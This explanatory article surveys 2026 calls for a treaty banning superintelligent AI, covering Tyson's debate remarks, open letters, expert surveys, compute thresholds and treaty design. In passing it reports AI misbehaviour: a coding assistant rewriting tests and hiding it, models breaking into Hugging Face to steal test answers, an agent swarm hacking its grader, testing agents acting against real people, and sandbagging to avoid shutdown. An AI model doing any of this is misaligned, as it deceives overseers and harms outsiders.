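# Scientists' Calls for an International Treaty Banning Superintelligent AI

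## What are the scientists asking for?

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would be better than the best humans at essentially every mental task. It does not exist yet, but several companies say they are working towards it. Many scientists and other public figures want governments to ban that work through an international treaty. One of them is the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who directs the Hayden Planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. He called for the ban on 17 March 2026, in the last minutes of a public debate on AI he hosted at the museum.

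According to the transcript in AMNH's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), Tyson began his closing remarks with advances that people are already used to, such as computers that beat the best chess players, Siri, and satnavs that find the quickest route. He said nobody writes to Congress about these, and he expected much more AI of this sort in daily life by 2030. He welcomed it because it brings new medicines and a better understanding of the body. But he made an exception for "the AI that transcends all of our intelligence". He called that branch "lethal" and said that nobody should build it and that "everyone needs to agree to that by treaty".

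Tyson is somewhat confident that this will happen, based on the Cold War. Washington and Moscow came to see that a nuclear attack by either side would bring retaliation and kill everybody, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. Tyson says this led people to negotiate regulations on the weapons and reduce the stockpiles. He expects the same with superintelligence as its dangers become "more and more real". Whether or not his history is quite right, his argument depends on people seeing the danger before somebody builds superintelligence.

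In the museum's transcript of Tyson's widely quoted remarks, "lethal" and "No one should build it" are part of what he predicts people will say once they come to the table. Only the sentence about the treaty is plainly in his own voice, but he had just said he agreed with another panellist who wanted a ban, so it seems fair to take the whole passage as his opinion. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* prints "Nobody should build it", and quotes him calling treaties "the best we have as humans", where AMNH has "the best we have is humans". TechRadar's version makes better sense. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) covers a New York street interview from September 2026 in which he made the same distinction between AI in general and its "edge", but asked for guardrails on the edge, which is a looser demand than a ban.

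The panellist he agreed with was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two other panellists, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Columbia University statistician Cynthia Rush, thought Soares too gloomy. When Tyson asked each panellist to describe 2030, Soares said he hoped world leaders would by then be putting in place a treaty against the rush to smarter-than-human AI. He said the world need not look very different from today. Self-driving cars could stay, and so could Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps in the search for new drugs. He would even leave autonomous weapons to a separate debate. He thought all this would be easier than nuclear arms control.

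Soares had asked for the same thing six days earlier at Harvard. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he exempted self-driving cars, medical research and "even chatbots" from the ban. In his view, governments would carry out the ban by either shutting down advanced AI research or locking down the computing power it needs. Much of the later argument depends on the second option, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how companies build these systems.

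### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote, unlike ordinary software, which is a list of instructions written by a programmer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes the method that produces these numbers, called deep learning. Data pass through layers of small processing units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each connection between two units has a strength, or "weight". The developers show the model an example and compare its output with the right answer. If the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers repeat this process billions or trillions of times.

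In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous number of passages from across the internet. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, the developers make the model more useful. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they like and penalises outputs they don't. Human raters sometimes decide the rewards, though in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer.

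Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the rewards, and the training process finds the weights. Soares says that engineers grow a model more than they program it. Rush objected that there is no mystery in the machine, because it is a mathematical equation that one could write out on a stack of paper a mile high. Both descriptions seem right, since every weight is visible but hardly anyone can tell what a given weight is for.

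[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "Both descriptions hold: every weight is visible, and hardly anyone can tell what a given weight is for."]

Training rewards what developers can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. Soares gives the example of a coding assistant that is asked for a program that passes certain tests and sometimes rewrites the tests to make them easier. When told off, it apologises, but sometimes does it again and hides it better. Nobody instructed it to cheat, but training had rewarded it for passing tests, and changing a test is one way to pass. (The museum's transcript attributes this story to Schmidt, but Schmidt goes on to argue against it, and The Tech reports that Soares told it at Harvard.)

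### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

At the debate, Soares defined superintelligence as AI "better than the best humans at every mental task". Schmidt's definition was much more demanding: intelligence greater than the sum of what humans can do. Tyson was less exact, referring to AI that transcends all human intelligence just after naming artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the frontier that may be dangerous. AGI usually means a lower level of ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A treaty banning AGI would therefore forbid some systems that Schmidt's definition would allow.

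Today's models fall short of all three definitions, though the gap has narrowed. By the same assessment, AI agents at the end of 2025 could complete about 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and the trend suggested they could complete tasks of several days by 2030. As of December 2026, the leading models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they remain unreliable at some other kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

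Training a model to predict human text doesn't limit it to human ability. A panellist illustrated this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars in the sky night after night. A machine that had only his journal, and had to predict the next entry, would do best by discovering the laws of planetary motion. Johannes Kepler found those laws in Brahe's records, though Brahe himself never did. The example leaves open whether present methods will produce models that exceed human ability.

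Many people who expect superintelligence expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Some arithmetic shows why this worries them. If the first generation of models takes a year to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research on the next, the second generation takes six months and the third takes three. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 2, every later generation arrives within two years of the start. If AI doubles the speed of research only once, each later generation takes six months, and progress is quick but steady. This calculation ignores bottlenecks in real research, such as waiting for an experiment to show whether a new method works.

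The best recent evidence on which case applies comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the gain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. Outsiders have to take part of this on trust, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it allowed several plausible readings.

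A doubling in the pace of research also does not yet mean that each gain is speeding up the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, as in the first case above. Cotra works at METR and did not see the unredacted report. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. For people who want a treaty, this leaves less time to negotiate one.

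### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 50,000 such chips working at full speed would need a little over three weeks.

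Computing power matters for enforcing a ban because model weights and ideas are easy to copy, while 50,000 chips fill a large building and draw a lot of electricity. Several proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

The difficulty is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find methods that get the same performance from fewer operations, which they call algorithmic progress. The assessment cites an estimate that efficiency improves two to six times a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. The compute behind the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year. Combined, these two trends increase the effective compute behind the leading models 10 to 30 times a year.

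### What a treaty would involve

Tyson's third step has several stages. Negotiators first agree on a text. A government that signs it mostly announces that it intends to join, although international law then obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides. It commits to the treaty by ratifying it. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. President Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. A treaty takes effect once it has the ratifications its text requires, and it binds only the states that join. Many arms treaties also let a member leave after giving notice. "Everyone needs to agree" is thus a demanding condition, since a single country outside the treaty with enough chips could keep working on superintelligence.

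Verification is how the parties to a treaty check that the others comply. They may have to declare what they own, admit inspectors, or accept cameras and sensors in their facilities. For a ban on superintelligence, the obvious things to check are chips, data centres and large training runs. Arms-control experts use the term "breakout" for when a party leaves the treaty or cheats, then develops what the treaty forbids before the others can react. The faster a party could do this, the better the checks have to be.

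The drafters would also have to decide how long the ban lasts. A moratorium, or pause, halts the work for a fixed or provisional period. A prohibition has no end date, though it may state conditions for lifting it. Tyson's words describe a prohibition without conditions. Soares spoke more narrowly of stopping smarter-than-human AI built "with anything remotely like the modern technology", whose workings nobody understands. His ban might not cover a different technology that people did understand.

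In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended a ban that would hold until there is both a scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This sounds milder than Tyson's version, but how much milder depends on who decides that a consensus exists. If every member state has a veto, the ban could last as long as one with no conditions.

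## Who has made the call, and how much does their word count?

The two conditions that Tegmark defended come from the Statement on Superintelligence, which his institute published in October 2025. It is the best-known call for a ban and one of a series of public appeals about dangerous AI that began in March 2023. The signers of these appeals don't all want the same thing, though campaigners often cite the appeals together as if they did. Some of the most eminent signers have endorsed very different demands within a few months.

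### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute also organised the first of the letters. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The laboratories carried on training. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, signed the letter. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of who signed what, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did.

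Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence whose signers agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. It does not propose a ban, a pause or any other specific measure. The heads of all the major AI companies signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does propose a restriction, and no company leader had signed it when it launched.

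In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI may never do and what nobody may use it for. They left the list open but gave examples, such as AI that copies itself without human help and AI that designs biological weapons. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes the route they suggest: governments draft the lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, international forums endorse them, and diplomats eventually negotiate a binding treaty. The call seeks a treaty, but not a ban on superintelligence. A rule against self-copying AI would prohibit some systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and it might still allow a superintelligence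 that stayed on its owner's computers.

The Statement on Superintelligence came a month later. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement contains nothing else and does not mention a treaty, so Tyson's demand goes further on that point.

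The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 prominent signers on launch day. The total had passed 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the Future of Life Institute's own list gives 134,015. That figure did not change between March and June 2026, so it may be out of date. Anyone can sign. The institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and confirms some names by contacting the person.

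*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the most notable signers. It is the institute's press release for the launch, though the institute's website dates it to March 2026. The signers include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Admiral Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer, also signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, an adviser to the Pope on AI, the actor Stephen Fry, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Hardin counts five Nobel laureates. Besides Hinton, whose prize was the only one related to AI, these appear to be the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn, who led an organisation that won the peace prize.

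These people disagree about what they signed. In the press release, Tegmark says experts want to ban superintelligence. Russell says in the same document that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio describes how to advance safely towards superintelligence, by first working out how to design systems that cannot harm people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary", which sounds like a reason never to build it. For now the disagreement has little practical effect, because a rule that forbids something until somebody proves it safe is a ban for as long as nobody can prove it. That would change only if a company claimed to have the proof.

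The text closest to Tyson's demand is an article by Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international prohibition with checks on compliance. Member countries would prevent anyone from developing it on their territory. If an outsider tried, they could respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti names no condition for lifting the ban and sees no technical solution that would keep people in control of such systems. The article appeared in June 2026 in the online magazine Persuasion. Some reposts wrongly credit it to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who has a column there.

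### What the companies' own scientists ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for international action milder than a ban. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down AI development, in case the world ever needs to. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

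The timing of the call reflected OpenAI's recent disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The signers worry most about recursive self-improvement by AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. They also argue that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals.

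It is less clear how much this tells us about the employees' own views. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers disagree among themselves. The text is cautious, as one would expect of a statement that suits the management of several rival companies. Both employees who would go further and employees who hope nobody ever slows development could sign it.

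In September more than 20 researchers published a paper on what they call an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement compresses years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki wrote it with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and others, all in a personal capacity. They give figures from inside Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did there with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A tentative extrapolation suggests that by the middle of 2028 AI could carry out research projects that last months. They expect medical cures and other benefits to arrive years sooner, but warn that AI could outpace society's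 ability to adapt, that checks on power could weaken, and that people could lose control of AI, which at the extreme could mean extinction. They want governments to start preparing now.

The most recent letter is narrower. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would set standards for containment (keeping a model from reaching systems it should not) and keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. A month earlier, six large technology companies had signed a White House safety accord that has no formal means of enforcement, and the scientists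 said such voluntary promises were not enough.

| Appeal | What the signers or author would forbid | How long, and what ends it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Voluntary halt, otherwise a government moratorium |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing | – | None named |
| Red Lines, September 2025 | Certain uses and behaviours, still to be chosen | No end date | Eventually a binding treaty |
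| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | None named |
| Tyson, March 2026 | Building superintelligence | No end date or condition | Treaty |
| Miotti, June 2026 | Developing superintelligence | No end date or condition | US law and an international agreement |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | International effort with US support |
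| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | No ban reported | – | Preparation by governments |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Connecting new models capable of cyberattacks to outside networks | An initial period | International body with standards and a register |

Only Tyson and Miotti ask for both a ban on superintelligence and an international agreement to impose it. Most of the scientists who have spoken up since then want standards, preparation or the means to slow down. In just over a year, Hinton and Bengio signed the Red Lines, the Statement on Superintelligence and the containment letter, and helped to write the September paper. These positions are compatible, since someone who wants a ban may well want containment in the meantime. But a signature shows only that a person finds a demand acceptable, not which one they would choose. Writing a paper with two supporters of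 a ban also doesn't make Pachocki or Clark supporters of one.

### Which experts know about what

A call for a treaty depends on three claims: that superintelligence could be built soon, that it is likely to be lethal, and that a treaty is the right remedy. Hardly anyone is an expert on all three.

The people who train AI models are best placed to judge whether superintelligence is feasible soon, especially those inside the companies, who see systems and internal figures that nobody else does. They also have the most to gain if investors believe them, which is a reason for caution about any one company's forecasts. But that incentive does not explain why Hinton and Bengio, who do not work for these companies, agree with them. An astrophysicist such as Tyson or Mather can follow the argument and check the arithmetic, but has no evidence of his own to add.

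Even specialists have been poor at predicting when AI will outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey only one year earlier had put the date at 2060. Because the estimate moved by 13 years in a single year, the date itself deserves little trust, though the direction of the change is informative.

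Whether superintelligence would be lethal is a harder question, because nobody has seen one. Researchers who study how trained models come to pursue goals that nobody chose have the most relevant knowledge, and so perhaps do security engineers, who know how often containment fails. Leading researchers in the wider field disagree. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. LeCun did not sign the October letter, and according to Reuters, he thinks the recent incidents are mostly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. All three helped to found modern deep learning, so their eminence can't settle the question.

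Surveys are better evidence than letters on this point, because a letter shows who signed but not how many people read it and declined. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%, which means that a minority gave much higher figures. A second group, asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. A third group, asked about only the next 100 years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14%.

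These answers can't all be good estimates. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10% and the group asked the broader question gave 5%. The researchers were probably reacting to the wording, so the difference means little. About 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more or less likely than others to reply. Even so, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

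Many of them are not experts on this risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them.

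Knowing how to train a neural network does little to help someone judge whether China and the United States would keep a treaty. That judgment takes experience in negotiating arms treaties, inspecting weapons sites or running intelligence services. A few people with such experience signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Mullen and Rice have dealt with nuclear rivals, Fihn has campaigned for a treaty against nuclear weapons, and Jon Wolfsthal worked on the National Security Council. Their signatures probably count for more than Hinton's on this question, although the statement does not mention a treaty.

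AI researchers seem unconvinced by calls for a halt. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while about 38% said faster progress would. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms existed. About three quarters also thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which gives them little reason to support a ban. Both surveys predate the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic, and repeating them might give quite different results.

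### How Tyson changed his mind

Tyson has taken more than one side on this. In 2018 he chaired an earlier debate on AI at the same museum, with Tegmark on the panel, and ended it by describing an "epiphany" from two days before (American Museum of Natural History, *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, 2018). He had said publicly that AI didn't frighten him because he could always unplug it or shoot it. Then he heard a guest on Sam Harris's podcast discuss his remark. The guest said that a powerful AI whose makers keep it in a box, cut off from the world, "gets out of the box every time".

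Tyson worked out for himself why that might be so. The AI would understand what he felt and wanted, and could find an argument to persuade him to let it out. He compared people to chimpanzees who have agreed not to enter a room because something bad will happen there. A human throws a banana into the room, which the chimps had not thought of, and catches one of them. Tyson had forgotten the guest's name, but the guest was almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, later Soares's co-author.

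The epiphany did not last, or at least he did not act on it. In June 2023, days after the heads of the AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, he spoke at a technology conference in New York (dates from the organiser, Domino Data Lab, 2023). InformationWeek's *Neil deGrasse Tyson on Calling Out Bad Data and Appreciating AI* reports that he did not think AI was "uniquely placed to end civilization" compared with other powerful tools, but thought people should fear it enough to watch closely what they do with it. In a Fox News Radio interview, apparently from about the same time, he called many of the fears overblown and said he expected society to adjust to AI as it had to other inventions.

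He was just as relaxed about two years later, when his podcast StarTalk had Adam Becker as a guest. Becker is a science writer with a doctorate in cosmology whose book *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's ideas about the future. In the episode, *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, Becker calls the idea of a godlike AI incoherent and says it isn't coming. He argues that intelligence is not a single number that a computer can increase. He adds that exponential growth always ends, as it did with the shrinking of computer chips.

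Neither of Becker's arguments seriously weakens the idea of superintelligence as Soares defines it. An AI could meet that definition even if intelligence can't be measured by a single number. Exponential growth does end, but Becker gives no reason to think it will end below human ability. The compute behind the largest models kept growing after chips stopped shrinking so fast, because companies bought more chips. His other complaint, that a few very rich people would control such a machine, is a reason to worry about superintelligence if it comes.

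Tyson ended that episode by saying that a horse runs wild without a harness, but with one it does what you need and is still a horse. He hoped for more wisdom of this kind about inventions. This is an argument for controlling AI, which is the opposite of saying that no one should build it.

Shortly before the 2026 debate, Tyson interviewed Hinton for the StarTalk podcast. The summary of the episode, *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton*, mentions a "Volkswagen Effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. A model might deliberately do badly in a test so that nobody unplugs it, which bears directly on Tyson's earlier answer that he would pull the plug. A few weeks later, he listened to Soares for an evening and agreed with him.

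His views on ordinary AI have hardly changed. In 2023 he used chess computers and navigation apps to argue that people were worrying too much, and in 2026 he used the same examples to show which kinds of AI to leave alone. But he now puts superintelligence in a separate class. He has not cited any new finding that persuaded him, and the argument about the box was eight years old. He seems to have been persuaded by people who know the subject better, which is a respectable way to change one's mind, but it means that his opinion is not independent of theirs. According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, he also disclosed at the debate that he is part of a class action against Anthropic for pirating books, including nine of his. The claim gives him no obvious reason to want superintelligence banned, though it may have made him less sympathetic to the industry.

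### Do famous signatures lend false authority?

InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that Tyson himself made a version of this criticism in June 2023. He complained that when heads of AI companies tell people to be afraid, "we presume they understand what they're talking about". If that complaint is fair, it applies even more to astrophysicists, actors and dukes. Most of the hundreds of famous signatories probably trust the same few researchers, though readers may assume that each of them looked into the matter and reached the same conclusion. The organisers also choose whom to approach, and they do not publish who declined.

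Famous names bring attention. Soares had been saying much the same as Tyson for years, and at greater length that evening, but TechRadar noted that the clip of Tyson was the one that circulated widely online. The Center for AI Safety had another purpose for its 2023 statement. It wanted experts who were privately worried to see how many others were, which a letter can show without proving anything about AI.

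Campaigners also reply, more directly, that the public should decide how much risk to accept. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says in Hardin's release that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, made a similar point at Tyson's debate, saying that a handful of unelected people are making these decisions. On this view, Prince Harry needs no qualifications to sign, because he is one of the eight billion people who would bear the risk. The second condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, public support, reflects the same idea.

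This reply seems right, though limited. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everybody, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. Researchers can argue about whether the true chance is 1% or 20%, but their knowledge of machine learning can't determine what chance is worth taking for faster cures. People who face the risk can reasonably refuse it even at 1%.

But the reply covers only judgements about what is acceptable, and the famous signers sometimes make factual claims too. Fry says in the same press release that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control. That doesn't follow from the definition, which concerns how well a system performs at mental tasks. Whether people could control such a system is a question of fact, on which Schmidt and Soares disagree. Tyson has as much right as anyone to say that no one should build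 superintelligence, but when he calls it lethal he is also making a claim of fact, which is only as good as the arguments he took from Soares and Hinton.

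## Why ban this kind of AI and not just regulate it?

The arguments that Tyson took from Soares exist in a longer form. Four of Soares's colleagues, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and explained why they think nothing milder would do. They admit that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they regard superintelligence as an exception. Their reasoning comes down to five claims and a conclusion:

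1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make it reliably safe.
3. If it goes wrong, the damage could be worldwide and permanent.
4. Tests before release would not reliably catch the problem.
5. A company or country that stops on its own only hands the lead to somebody else.
6. So everybody has to agree not to build it.

A person can doubt these claims and still want a ban. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within 15 years, a 50% chance that its makers can't control it by then, and a 20% chance that an uncontrolled one kills everybody. Multiplying the three gives a 5% chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues use 10% as their example and note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. To justify a ban, though, the risk has to be serious, a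 ban has to work better than other ways of reducing it, and people have to gain more than they lose by waiting.

### How close is it?

The most striking evidence that superintelligence may be close comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Computer scientists had been trying to settle whether VP equals VNP since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described the proofs in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and Lance Fortnow called the theorem the year's most important result in computational complexity "for now". Eleven days later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*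 (2026).

In the same month, the research group Epoch AI got less dramatic results when it tested six recent models on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

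*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave several reasons a few weeks earlier why benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often compare new models with old ones instead of with people. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test. In that earlier round, the best models averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, so the failures in November are not very reassuring.

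The proofs and the failures at Epoch have a common explanation. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for every correct one, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research plan is good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A superintelligence, as Soares defines it, would have to be better than people at both kinds of task.

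How soon that happens may depend on how much of AI research has checkable answers, because a model that is excellent at those parts could help people make progress on the rest. METR found that Anthropic's research now runs at about twice its earlier pace, which suggests that a fair amount of the work is checkable. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he found that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

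All this supports the claim that superintelligence may come soon, though not that it will. That possibility is probably enough reason to pursue a treaty, which could take years to negotiate. But even if superintelligence is decades away, a ban could have drawbacks much sooner. The draft by Scher and colleagues would halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. If the ban worked, companies would lose products that they might otherwise sell within a few years.

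### Control and testing

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could align a superintelligence, because developers can't reliably align the models they have now. Users can still phrase a request so that a model produces what its developers tried to prevent. Models also cheat at tasks and lie to their users, despite developers' efforts to stop this. Nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice.

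British government researchers also say that nobody has solved alignment. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows what a failure of control can look like. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of AI agents that behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network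 of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

The AI Security Institute had its own incident when agents in a test of hacking skills went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff paused the riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began watching the tests in real time. They resumed most of the work about two months after reporting the incident. An optimist can fairly say that people noticed the failure and fixed it before anything terrible happened. Soares would answer, as he did at the museum, that this approach is fine while AI is still a lot dumber than people.

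According to AMNH's transcript, Schmidt conceded a major point to Soares that evening when he said that nobody knows how to test in advance for the new abilities that emerge in these models. He said a released model will therefore do something wrong and its makers will then correct it, so people have to be tolerant. Soares agreed about the testing but drew the opposite conclusion. He imagined asking nuclear power station engineers how they knew their plant wouldn't melt down, and hearing that one team was trying to work out what was going on inside while another measured whether it was currently exploding.

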